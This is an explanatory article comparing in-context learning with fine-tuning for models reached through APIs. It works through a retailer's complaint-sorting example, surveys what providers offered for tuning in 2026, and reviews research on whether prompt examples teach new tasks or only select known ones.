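# Can in-context learning replace fine-tuning for models reached only through an API?

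## Two ways to adapt a model, and which of them APIs allow

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models through an API (application programming interface). A developer's software sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, but the developer never receives the model itself. The developer can adapt the model to a particular job by putting instructions, examples and documents into the text it receives, or by having it trained further if the provider permits this. In 2026 Google began allowing further training for several newer models, while OpenAI began phasing it out.

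### One dataset, two formulas

For example, a retailer gets complaints by email and wants to send each one to the right queue: billing, delivery, faulty product, staff conduct or other. Staff have already sorted 200 old complaints by hand. The queues overlap. A complaint about a refund delayed by a missing parcel could go to billing or delivery, and how staff sort such cases is easier to show with examples than to state as rules.

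Models process text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. If a complaint with its label takes about 100 tokens, the retailer's 200 cases take about 20,000. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, has a window of 200,000 tokens, according to *Claude 3 Haiku* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. For the Gemini 4 models that Google released in autumn 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for the input and answer combined. The retailer's 200 cases would therefore fill a tenth of the older window and about 2% of the newer one.

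The weights are the numbers inside the model, typically billions of them, that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. Write θ for all of them together, x for a new complaint, y for its queue and D for the 200 sorted cases. The retailer can paste D into the prompt, add the new complaint at the end and let the model continue the pattern. The model then predicts y from

p(y | D, x; θ)

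which means the probability of y given D and x, for a model with weights θ. Nothing after the semicolon changes. The probabilities shift only because the model's computation now runs over the sorted cases as well as the new complaint. Once the answer has gone out, nothing of D remains in the weights, and the next complaint needs the 200 cases all over again.

In-context learning means improvement on a task that comes from material in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. OpenAI's *Model optimization* uses the term few-shot learning when the prompt holds a few examples; with hundreds or thousands, as here, the usual term is many-shot prompting. D can instead be a page of rules or the company's returns policy. It can also depend on x. For example, a search system might fetch the twenty old complaints most similar to the new one and add only those, which is called retrieval.

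Fine-tuning uses the same 200 cases once, in advance. For each old complaint xᵢ with its correct queue yᵢ, the training program checks how much probability the model gives to the correct queue, and it averages the shortfall:

L(θ) = −(1/200) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

If the model gives the right queue a probability of 0.25, that case adds 1.39 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The program works out, for each weight that it may change, in which direction a small change would lower L, moves them all a little that way, and repeats. One full pass through the data is an epoch, and a run may take several. (Pushing L all the way to zero would be a mistake, since the model could get there by memorising 200 emails.) The result is a new set of weights:

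θ → θ*, using D

p(y | x; θ*)

The prediction no longer takes D as an input. Whatever the model learned from the 200 cases is now stored in θ*, so the prompt can contain just the new complaint and perhaps a line of instruction.

A developer can also do both, which gives p(y | D′, x; θ*), where D′ is some other material in the prompt. OpenAI treats the two as complements. It says fine-tuning can use more examples than the context window holds, shorten prompts, keep sensitive data out of each request, and let a smaller, cheaper model do the work of a larger one. The first benefit depends heavily on the number of examples. A window of about a million tokens holds some 10,000 complaints like the retailer's, whereas in late 2025 Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples for a tuning job on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The retailer has 200 cases, far below either limit.

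Two hundred examples is also a realistic size for a training set. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises using at least 100 to 500. It tells customers to find the best prompt first, then fine-tune if errors keep recurring. It says prompting alone can be difficult for tasks that rely on intuitions the developer cannot formalise, and for classification where the model keeps adding text to the label. The retailer may well have both problems.

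### What the training signal is, and what it changes

The procedure above is supervised fine-tuning, in which every training case includes the answer to imitate. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers and the developer supplies a way of scoring them. On Google Cloud's version, the model samples several candidate responses for each prompt, along with the reasoning that led to them, and a reward function scores each candidate between −1 and 1. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, with the aim of raising the average score r(x, y) over answers y that the model draws from its own distribution p(y | x; θ). The score can come from an exact match with a reference answer, a second Gemini model acting as judge, or the developer's own code. Developers can combine up to 16 such functions, each with its own weight.

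Reinforcement tuning is probably the wrong tool for the complaints, although a reward of 1 for the right queue and −1 for a wrong one would work. Google's supervised tuning leaves the model's intermediate reasoning out of the training, while its reinforcement tuning trains on that reasoning directly, so the added complexity is worthwhile when an answer takes several steps to reach and a program can check it. Google Cloud recommends reinforcement tuning for tasks such as writing code or database queries, and supervised tuning for classification. Reinforcement tuning needs less data, often dozens to a few hundred prompts. Preference tuning trains on pairs of a better and a worse response and suits matters of tone.

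How many of the weights change is a separate matter. Full fine-tuning may alter all of them. The cheaper alternative is to freeze θ and train a small add-on, called an adapter. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers (matrices), and LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is but adds the product of two thin ones:

W* = W + BA

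Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, training sets only 65,536 numbers, around 0.4% as many. The adapted model still has different weights (θ* is θ plus the adapter), so LoRA is a form of fine-tuning. It works with either training signal. Google's reinforcement tuning, for example, updates a LoRA adapter. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality.

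### Levels of access

How much of this a developer can do depends on what the provider exposes.

Text-only access lets a developer condition the model on any D that fits the window, as in p(y | D, x; θ), but not change θ. Until recently, it also gave developers some control over how the model picks its next token, most famously through temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Providers are now withdrawing these controls. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 removed temperature and two related settings, and requests that include them fail. On the Flash models that Google released in July 2026, custom values for these settings have no effect, according to Google Cloud. The same models also reject a request that ends with a turn in the model's own voice, so developers can't write the first words of the answer for the model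 to continue. None of these controls could teach a model the retailer's queues, but without them developers have to rely even more on the wording of the prompt.

Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text, though they still don't give access to the weights. If the model gave a complaint 0.52 for "billing" and 0.45 for "delivery", the retailer could see this and pass the complaint to a person. Probabilities also make it easier to compare prompts. The model's confidence may differ a good deal between two prompts that both get 170 of the 200 old cases right, and an automated search for better prompts can use that difference.

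A provider-run fine-tuning service changes the weights on the developer's behalf. On Google's service, the developer uploads a file of examples and chooses a base model. The number of epochs, the size of the adapter and the size of the training steps are optional, and Google Cloud suggests leaving them at their defaults for the first attempt. The service returns the address of a tuned model, which the developer can call like any other. The developer never receives the tuned weights θ*, and so cannot use them elsewhere.

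Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, give full access to the weights, so anyone can download them and train them in any way their hardware allows. Closed models, whose weights the provider keeps private, offer only one of the earlier levels of access. Cloud companies run tuning services for open-weight models too, but if one of these services closes, the developer can still train the model on another machine, whereas a developer who loses the tuning service for a closed model can only prompt it.

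### What the providers offer at the end of 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, on a timetable it announced to developers on 7 May 2026. From that day, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. On 2 July, OpenAI also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models keep running until their base model shuts down, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 happens on 14 January 2027.

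Even before the wind-down, OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for its newer models. In April 2026, its public documentation did not list the GPT-5 models among those customers could fine-tune. For customers who had tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fast model, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended the untuned GPT-5.4 nano as a replacement. The official replacement for their fine-tuning is therefore in-context learning on a newer model.

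Google has moved in the opposite direction, after a gap in which its newer models could not be tuned. In April 2026 a developer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on a Google forum, asking which model to move to. Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to shut down on 17 June, and no Gemini 3 model was open to tuning. In June, Dev_Team1 wrote in *Allowlist request* that it was building a real-time interview product and had exhausted what it could do with prompts on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The team had its training data ready but could not find the model among the tunable ones.

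That problem no longer affects the smaller models. Google Cloud began offering limited supervised tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 20 May 2026 and opened a public preview for it and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 22 June. Tuning became generally available for both, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 19 October. Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, eleven weeks after releasing it. Reinforcement tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash has been in preview since 15 June. All of these models are in Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. The release notes to 23 November list no tuning for Gemini 3.1 Pro or any of the four Gemini 4 models released in October and November.

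With Anthropic the route was always narrow, and it now appears to be shut. In November 2024 the company's Claude 3 Haiku became generally available for fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, in a single region, Oregon. Bedrock was then the only fully managed service for tuning any Claude model, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). The model entered what AWS calls the Legacy state in Oregon on 10 March 2026 and reached its end of life there on 10 September. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* rules out new fine-tuning jobs from the first of those dates, and since the second even ordinary requests in that region fail. (Anthropic had retired the model on its own API in April.)

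No newer Claude seems to have replaced Claude 3 Haiku as a model customers can fine-tune. In June 2026 it was still the only Claude in the table of tunable models in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, three months after AWS had stopped accepting new jobs on it. Google's cloud also sells Claude models, and its release notes mention no tuning for them. AWS could have added a Claude model since June, so this is good evidence but not proof. Each of the seven Llama models in the same table has since reached its end of life on Bedrock or entered the Legacy state, but their weights, unlike Claude's, are public.

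A developer choosing a model at the end of 2026 will therefore often have to compare a recent model that only takes prompts with a smaller or older one that can also be trained. A controlled experiment would instead use the same model for both methods and test whether D helps more in the prompt or in the weights. When the models differ, prompting can win because the newer model is better to begin with, so the result doesn't show whether in-context learning is the better method.

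### Five meanings of "replace"

Whether a prompt can replace fine-tuning also depends on what has to stay the same, and there are at least five candidates.

The obvious one is accuracy, meaning that the prompted model sorts as many new complaints correctly as the tuned one when the new complaints resemble the old. In the closest published case to the retailer's, Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the vendor's own model to moderate comments on internet forums raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut the tokens per query by 85%. That is a large gain, on a model that was small even at the time. It would count against prompting only if the untuned model had been given the same training cases in its prompt. The 85% reduction shows only that the earlier prompt was much longer, not that it contained those cases.

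Equal generalisation is a stricter requirement. Next spring the retailer may start selling in Portugal, or add furniture to a catalogue of clothes, and receive complaints that differ systematically from all 200 examples. Researchers call such cases out-of-distribution, and cases from the same source as the examples in-distribution. Two methods that perform equally well on in-distribution cases can perform differently on out-of-distribution ones, and either method may do better.

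At 100 tokens a case, three epochs of training process 60,000 tokens, once. The prompted model processes an extra 20,000 tokens with every complaint, so it reaches the same total at the third complaint. These totals don't convert directly into money, because the price of a token differs between training, a tuned model and an ordinary one. But since the prompted model's extra tokens add up with every complaint, a prompt that is a good substitute for fine-tuning at fifty complaints a day may be a poor one at fifty thousand.

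Fine-tuning stores the adaptation in the weights θ*, so the tuned model sorts complaints the retailer's way even when a caller sends no examples. The prompted model reverts to its defaults whenever D is missing. However, D is a text file that the retailer can use with another provider's model the same day, while θ* is tied to one base model and lasts only as long as the provider keeps that model running.

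The last is safety. Both further training and a long enough prompt can alter more than the behaviour they target, including a model's readiness to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic said in 2024 that its fine-tuning technique preserved the low risk of harmful outputs in the Claude 3 models. A claim like that can be tested before release because θ* is fixed. A prompted model can't be tested in the same way. Its weights passed whatever tests the provider ran, but D can be different in every request, and some of it may come from people the developer doesn't know, such as the customers who write the complaints.

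## Three answers to the question and the reasons behind them

Developers and AI companies disagree about how far a prompt can replace fine-tuning. Some think prompts are now enough for most uses. Others think certain kinds of adaptation require changing the model's weights, however good the prompt is. A third group thinks the two methods do different jobs and should be used together. These positions overlap. Andrew Ng, in his DeepLearning.AI letter *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, estimates that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees fine-tuning could get good results with simpler techniques, but he knows of no better way than fine-tuning for the other 25%. Much of the disagreement is about which tasks belong in that 25%, and whether that share is shrinking.

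### Prompts are now enough for most uses

OpenAI took this position in May 2026, when it told developers it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. Its public notice gives the dates but no reasons. It gave the reasons in an email, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it therefore sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* has the same wording, and a developer who received the email confirms its dates in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. In 2025 OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to large companies, comparing an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to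 a tailored suit.

The point about instructions and formats is good, because developers often fine-tune to get consistent output, such as a label with nothing after it. If the retailer's old model wrote "billing, because the customer mentions a refund" and a newer model writes only "billing" when told to, the retailer has one less reason to fine-tune.

The point about demand is weaker. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for its GPT-5 models, so developers who wanted to use them had to rely on prompting, and interest in tuning the older GPT-4.1 would probably have fallen anyway. Developers also dispute the price claim. In another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, they complain of "huge hikes" in the prices of new models in 2026 and suspect that OpenAI is short of computing power. They are guessing about the motive, and OpenAI could still be right about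 prompting even if they are correct.

Couch (2026), in *You probably don't want to fine-tune*, makes a more detailed case from the developer's side, mainly about open-weight models. The developer has to find the smallest model that can learn the task, which is hard to predict without trying. Training on real customer data requires consent, and the model may memorise the data and reveal it to other users. Synthetic data avoids that problem but is less varied than real life. For example, Couch says that many models write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias Thorne when asked for a story. The developer must then choose five or ten training settings by trial and error, and build a way of scoring free text, often with a second model as judge. A single training run may cost only a few dollars, but the weeks of skilled work around it cost far more.

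Hosting is expensive as well. Couch supposes that a developer runs a tuned version of Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight Google model, on one rented H100, a data-centre chip that costs about $44,000 a year. The alternative is to send the same requests to Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 5 and pay by the token. He assumes the token mix of a coding agent, with 90% cached input (a repeated prompt opening, for which the provider reuses stored computation and charges a tenth of the price), 9% new input and 1% output. A million tokens then cost

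0.90 × $0.20 + 0.09 × $2 + 0.01 × $10 = $0.46

so $44,000 buys about 96 billion tokens. The rented chip pays off only if the tuned model handles an average of 182,000 tokens a minute, day and night, all year.

That calculation assumes that both models read the same number of tokens. This is reasonable for a coding agent, but not for the retailer, whose prompted model rereads the sorted cases with every complaint. At Couch's prices, and with the sorted cases cached, each complaint would cost the retailer about 0.4 cents, and the chip would pay for itself at around 28,000 complaints a day, a volume few retailers reach. Couch accepts that fine-tuning can make sense at very high volumes, or when answers can wait a day. A provider-run tuning service would also handle the hosting, though the developer would still have to do most of the other work.

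Couch's argument about time applies to hosted tuning too. A tuned model doesn't benefit from later improvements in base models, while a prompt can be moved to each new release. Couch reports that in late 2025 no model under 35 billion weights could complete a simple coding task of his even once in ten attempts. By April 2026, two models of roughly that size or smaller completed it nine times out of ten, and by September an 8-billion-weight model completed it eight times out of ten. This is one person's test on one task, but a team that spent those months tuning a small model for it would have gained little for the effort.

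A prompt is also easier to correct. Anthropic gives this as a reason to prefer prompting, since people can read a prompt, see exactly what information the model received and try a change at once. Suppose the retailer merges its billing and delivery queues. With a prompt, it relabels the cases in a text file, and the next complaint goes to the new queue. If that works badly, it restores the old file. With a tuned model, it has to relabel the cases, train again and test the result, and nobody can tell from the weights which old case caused a mistake. However, even a small edit to a readable prompt may have unexpected effects. *Prompt Baking* (2024), a paper on turning prompts into weight changes, describes the space of possible prompts as "often highly chaotic".

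### Some adaptation needs new weights

In August 2026, three months after the email, OpenAI's guide still listed its four advantages of fine-tuning, but not all of them help show whether new weights are necessary. Shorter prompts save money and time even if a long prompt would be just as accurate. Keeping sensitive data out of requests is a privacy benefit, although Couch's warning about memorised data weakens it. Room for more examples affects what the model can learn, but it matters for fewer tasks now that context windows hold a million tokens.

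The argument from smaller models is stronger. Ng has seen teams prompt a large model successfully and then find it too slow, or less often too expensive, as usage grows. A smaller model may not be good enough with the same prompt, but fine-tuning can bring it up to the larger model's level on that one task. Couch would answer that the team should wait a few months for a better small model, but a company with customers today may not be able to wait.

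Ng also thinks fine-tuning can be a good approach when the rules for a decision are so hard to write down that even people need to see many cases before they can make it. For example, a chatbot might have to decide whether to escalate a frustrated customer to a manager or just issue a refund. If the company has written procedures for its staff, those can go straight into a prompt. Ng also gives the example of a chatbot that makes the right API call 95% of the time with a prompt when the business needs 99%, a difference that matters if the calls issue refunds.

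The retailer's overlapping queues are this kind of problem. But Ng's argument mainly shows that examples can do what written rules can't, and examples can also go in a prompt. To conclude that the task needs new weights, one must also show that a model learns more from 200 cases by training on them than by reading them.

His argument about style has the same gap, though it may be harder to fill with a prompt. Ng's team fine-tuned a model to sound like him because his verbal habits are too numerous to describe. Similarly, a developer in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters because a prompt with retrieval "isn't enough for a solid/consistent personality". *Prompt Baking* offers a possible explanation, citing earlier work in which a prompt's influence faded as the generated text grew longer. A 300-token character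 description is most of what the model reads at the start of a chat, but about 1% of it after 30,000 tokens. The weights changed by fine-tuning are used to compute every token. However, OpenAI claims in its email that newer models follow instructions better, and the developer doesn't mention trying one.

### Can a model learn on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, has a broader complaint about prompting. In a June essay, Patel (2025) writes that he has probably spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rates the models five out of ten at this, but the score bothers him less than the lack of improvement. His human editors got better over months by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked, whereas with a model he can only keep adjusting the prompt. He compares this to sending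 each saxophone pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes became.

Some of Patel's own experience suggests otherwise. When he writes an essay with a model and replaces its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions for the next paragraph become good. So the model can pick up his taste from the context, but it loses this when the session ends. Written summaries only partly solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compresses long sessions into a summary, and Patel finds that it often then undoes an optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it. These examples are mostly about keeping what the model has learned. With the saxophone analogy, he makes the stronger claim that some skills can't be conveyed in words at all.

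Patel doesn't think today's fine-tuning solves the problem either, because reinforcement fine-tuning would need a purpose-built training environment for each part of an editor's job, and human editors don't learn that way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in a reply under Patel's essay. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve these podcast tasks, but that nobody has made it easy to use yet. He thinks models differ from people only in degree, because they learn less from each experience and are worse at judging their own work. Patel's essay supports today's fine-tuning only if Greenblatt is right. Otherwise, it's an argument for a method other than prompting or current fine-tuning.

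In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Patel put the problem to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei replied that "real learning" happens in context, and compared it to human learning on the job, though a little weaker and more short-term. He said a new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs is written down in the code. Amodei answered that this supports his point, because the context then contained everything the person would have had to learn. For video editing, he expects a future model to study past interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions, and to ask the staff questions.

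Amodei said that a million tokens can be days of human learning. At 250 words a minute, a million words take about 67 hours to read, or a little over eight working days. Six months of full-time reading would cover about 15 million words, far more than a million-token window holds. The comparison is rough, because an editor doesn't spend six months reading and much of what an editor takes in is sound and picture.

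Amodei regards longer windows as an engineering problem of training models on longer texts and finding the memory to serve them. When Patel pointed out that people report worse performance in very long contexts, Amodei said this can happen if a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it later serves. This explanation is plausible, but he gave no results from a model trained at the longer length. He said Anthropic was also working on models that keep learning after release, with a good chance of success within a year or two, though he expected most of the economic value to come without them.

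Companies have commercial interests on both sides of this question. Anthropic sells long contexts, while Engram, a start-up, sells an alternative way of giving models a memory of a company's work. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast by the investor Sequoia Capital, Engram's Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin argue that without major breakthroughs, storing, searching and rereading ever more context will be expensive, and confusing for models.

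### Prompts to find what works, training to keep it

People who favour combining the methods prefer to experiment with prompts, because a bad idea in a prompt takes only a few minutes to test. OpenAI describes a loop in which the developer writes tests, improves the prompt against them, fine-tunes if the task calls for it and tests again. Each round should produce better prompts and better training data. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends putting the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning into the training data. Ng describes a version with two models, in which a large prompted model writes the examples and a small one trains on them.

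*Prompt Baking* goes further and trains the prompt itself into the model. If u is the prompt, the method looks for new weights θᵤ such that

p(y | x; θᵤ) ≈ p(y | u, x; θ)

which means that the new model without the prompt behaves like the old model with it. The developer no longer has to send u with every request, and its influence should no longer fade in a long conversation. But the target of the training is the prompted model's own behaviour, so there is no obvious source of better answers. If the retailer bakes in a prompt that gets 170 of 200 complaints right, it should expect about 170 from the new model. Training on the 200 cases as sorted by staff is a different matter, because the staff's answers correct the 30 mistakes. Training can make a good prompt permanent, or it can teach the model something the prompt didn't, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other.

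A developer can also use both methods, each for different content. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a 2023 passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, recommends fine-tuning for specialised tasks and styles but calls it less reliable for recalling facts. He compares putting information in a prompt to "taking an exam with open notes". Ng likewise finds retrieval much simpler than fine-tuning when a model needs a body of knowledge outside its training data. On this view, the retailer would fine-tune the model on its staff's sorting habits, which change slowly, and put the current returns policy in the prompt, which it can edit whenever the terms change.

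Memory could work in a similar way. In another reply under Patel's essay, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, says its fictional company achieves continuous learning by adding a fine-tuning run every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. The co-writer calls this "janky", but it would address Patel's complaint because the model would use its context during the day and training would save the useful part overnight.

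Running such a loop takes people and infrastructure. Laurie Voss of Arize, quoted by Sawers, says a few companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train continuously on their own products, while everyone else now improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model instead. Arize sells monitoring tools to the second group, so Voss has an interest in describing the market this way, but the description fits what providers have been doing. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, five weeks before it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's advice to repeat a loop of testing, prompting and training is still sound, but developers will soon need other companies' tools to follow it.

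### Where the answers part

The most basic disagreement is about whether examples in a prompt can give a model a new skill or only select one it gained in training. If they only select, OpenAI could still be right about most uses, because each new model has more skills to select from, but a task unlike anything in a model's training would need new weights. If models do learn new skills from the prompt, as Amodei thinks, the main limits are the length of the context and how well a model uses it.

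How prompting compares with fine-tuning also depends on the number of examples. The two might do equally well with 20 sorted complaints and differ widely with 20,000. Ng has seen good results from fine-tuning on 100 examples or fewer, so any advantage of fine-tuning doesn't necessarily require a huge dataset. If a test uses five examples in the prompt and five thousand for fine-tuning, we can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the method or from the data.

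People split along different lines over how to give a model new knowledge. Sanders, who recommends fine-tuning for other purposes, would put facts in the prompt, and so would Ng. Patel's doubts are about know-how that nobody has written down. An unfamiliar language or a new set of rules falls between facts, such as a returns policy, and skills, such as playing the saxophone. A book can describe it in full, but a reader still has to learn to use it.

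OpenAI told developers in May that prompting is cheaper than fine-tuning, but it recommends fine-tuning in its guide as a way to save on tokens at scale. Either can be cheaper, depending on how many requests a customer sends, how much of the prompt the provider can cache, and how often the customer has to retrain for a new base model.

Safety is also an argument for each method. Anthropic warns that fine-tuning can make a model lose general knowledge, and *Prompt Baking* notes that a fine-tuned model may be less robust than the original. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, but any request can contain untested text.

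## Do models learn from examples in the prompt or recognise tasks they already know?

Suppose the retailer pastes its 200 sorted complaints into a prompt and the model sends the next one to the right queue. The model may already have been able to sort complaints and used the examples only to identify the task, which researchers call task recognition. Or it may have learned from the examples how this retailer's staff sort complaints, which is task learning. Recognition isn't enough for a complaint about a refund delayed by a missing parcel, because billing and delivery are both sensible queues and only the staff's past choices show which one they use.

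### Recognition as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the recognition account a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) continues with "Polish". Nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples. But short biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model predicts the next word better if it can tell that it is reading a biography. Xie and colleagues call a hidden pattern of this sort a concept. On their account, the model infers which concept the lines of the prompt share, as it did with its training text, and continues accordingly.

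With c for a concept, the prediction is

p(y | D, x) = Σ p(y | D, x, c) · p(c | D, x)

where the sum runs over all the concepts the model knows. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, since concepts can vary continuously.) The last factor is how probable the model finds each concept after reading the prompt, and this is what the examples change. Say the model starts out thinking that a list of complaints is 1,000 times more likely to come with ratings of the customer's anger than with the names of queues, but each of the retailer's cases fits queue-sorting twice as well. Ten cases multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. After twenty cases, queue-sorting is ahead by about a thousand to one.

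On this account, examples can only select a concept the model already has, because a concept that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however many examples support it. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in the training data. Prompts also don't look like training text. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples gives the model some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's answers become as good as possible as the number of examples grows, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the noise from the joins. Longer examples help because the inputs, as well as the labels, carry evidence.

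To test this, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial training text from five concepts. Small models trained on it did better when the prompt contained more examples and when the examples were longer. Adding examples no longer helped when the models were trained on a single concept or on random sequences. It also didn't help a small model trained on all five concepts when the prompts came from five new ones. This last result is direct evidence for recognition, although a model trained on only five concepts may be a poor guide to one trained on much of the internet.

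### Wrong labels that do little harm

If examples only identify the task, it shouldn't matter much whether their labels are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using 26 datasets and six models, from one with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They ran each model in two ways, measuring the probability of each label given the text ("direct") or of the text given each label ("channel"). Each prompt held 16 examples, and in one condition they replaced every correct label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

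Making every label wrong hurt performance more in some cases. The performance of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, fell by nearly 10% on classification, though it was still better than with no examples. On multiple-choice questions, the model kept 97% of the benefit of examples.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples to find out why they helped. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they compared. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points. So the examples helped by showing what kind of text the task involved and which answers were possible. Using more than eight examples barely improved scores, whether the labels were right or wrong.

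Random labels would probably do little harm to the retailer's easy cases and a lot to the overlapping ones. Min and colleagues used tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or spotting hate speech. Once a model knows that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", it can do the rest from what it learned in training. But the names "billing" and "delivery" don't tell it which queue should get a complaint about a missing parcel. If random labels did little harm to all the retailer's cases, eight complaints and a list of the queues would work as well as 200 complaints, and the staff's labelling would add almost nothing.

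### How fixed weights can fit a new rule

The rival account is that a model learns from the examples in its prompt in roughly the way it would learn from a training set. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) credits Akyürek and colleagues (2022) and von Oswald and colleagues (2023) with showing that suitably designed transformers can carry out gradient-based learning, the step-by-step procedure used in fine-tuning. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models.

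It may seem odd that a model can do this without changing its weights, but a small example shows how. Suppose the hidden rule is y = 3x and the prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 6. A training program would look for a number w such that y = wx. If it starts from w = 0 and takes steps of size 0.1, its first step gives

w = 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5

For a new input of 4, it would then predict 1.5 × 4 = 6. The same prediction can also come from

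0.1 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 6

This form of the calculation no longer contains w. It multiplies the new input by each example input, then uses the products to weight the example outputs in a sum. This is close to what happens in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on information from others. A second layer can repeat the step on the remaining errors, 1.5 and 3, which gives the same result as increasing w to 2.25. A third layer gives the same result as increasing it to 2.625. The three layers' predictions are 6, 9 and 10.5, which approach the correct answer of 12 without any change to the transformer's weights.

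This shows that a transformer could learn from a prompt by gradient descent, but a language model may use another method. The arithmetic above uses a simplified form of attention, whereas ordinary attention rescales its weights to add up to 1. A commercial model's parameters also came from training on text, rather than being designed to fit lines to points.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on In-context Learning* that many models are also sensitive to the order of the examples. In the artificial-language tests by Xie and colleagues, accuracy differed by 10–40% between orderings of the same four examples. Neither the sum above nor the simple Bayesian calculation, which doubles the odds for each complaint, depends on order, so both accounts are approximations at best.

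The two explanations also overlap. A Bayesian predictor whose concepts include every rule of the form y = wx can select w = 3, even if that particular rule never appeared in its training. We could call this recognition, because the predictor already had the family of rules, or learning, because the specific rule is new. Under either name, the width of the family is what matters to a developer. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers that imitated a Bayesian predictor and still generalised to classes of function absent from their training. Dong and colleagues cite research by Raventós and others in which models became good at unseen tasks once their training tasks were diverse enough. The models that Xie and colleagues trained may have had too few concepts, only five, to generalise in this way.

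### Larger models learn more from the labels

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated recognition from learning by testing models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of prompt. The first was an ordinary prompt with correct labels. The second had random labels, as in the earlier experiment, so the model could only recognise the task. The third replaced each category's name with an arbitrary number, letter or symbol and did not describe the task. A model has to learn from the pairs in such a prompt that "1" means a negative review and "0" a positive one, because the mapping can't come from its training, particularly since it was redrawn for every test case.

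The tests used GPT-3 and two families of open models, Meta's LLaMA and OPT, with sizes from 350 million to 175 billion weights. With random labels, performance hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points better than chance after eight examples, and the largest did little better. With arbitrary labels, small models did badly and extra examples didn't help them. Large models improved steeply as examples were added, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with ordinary labels. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but still did worse than it did with ordinary labels.

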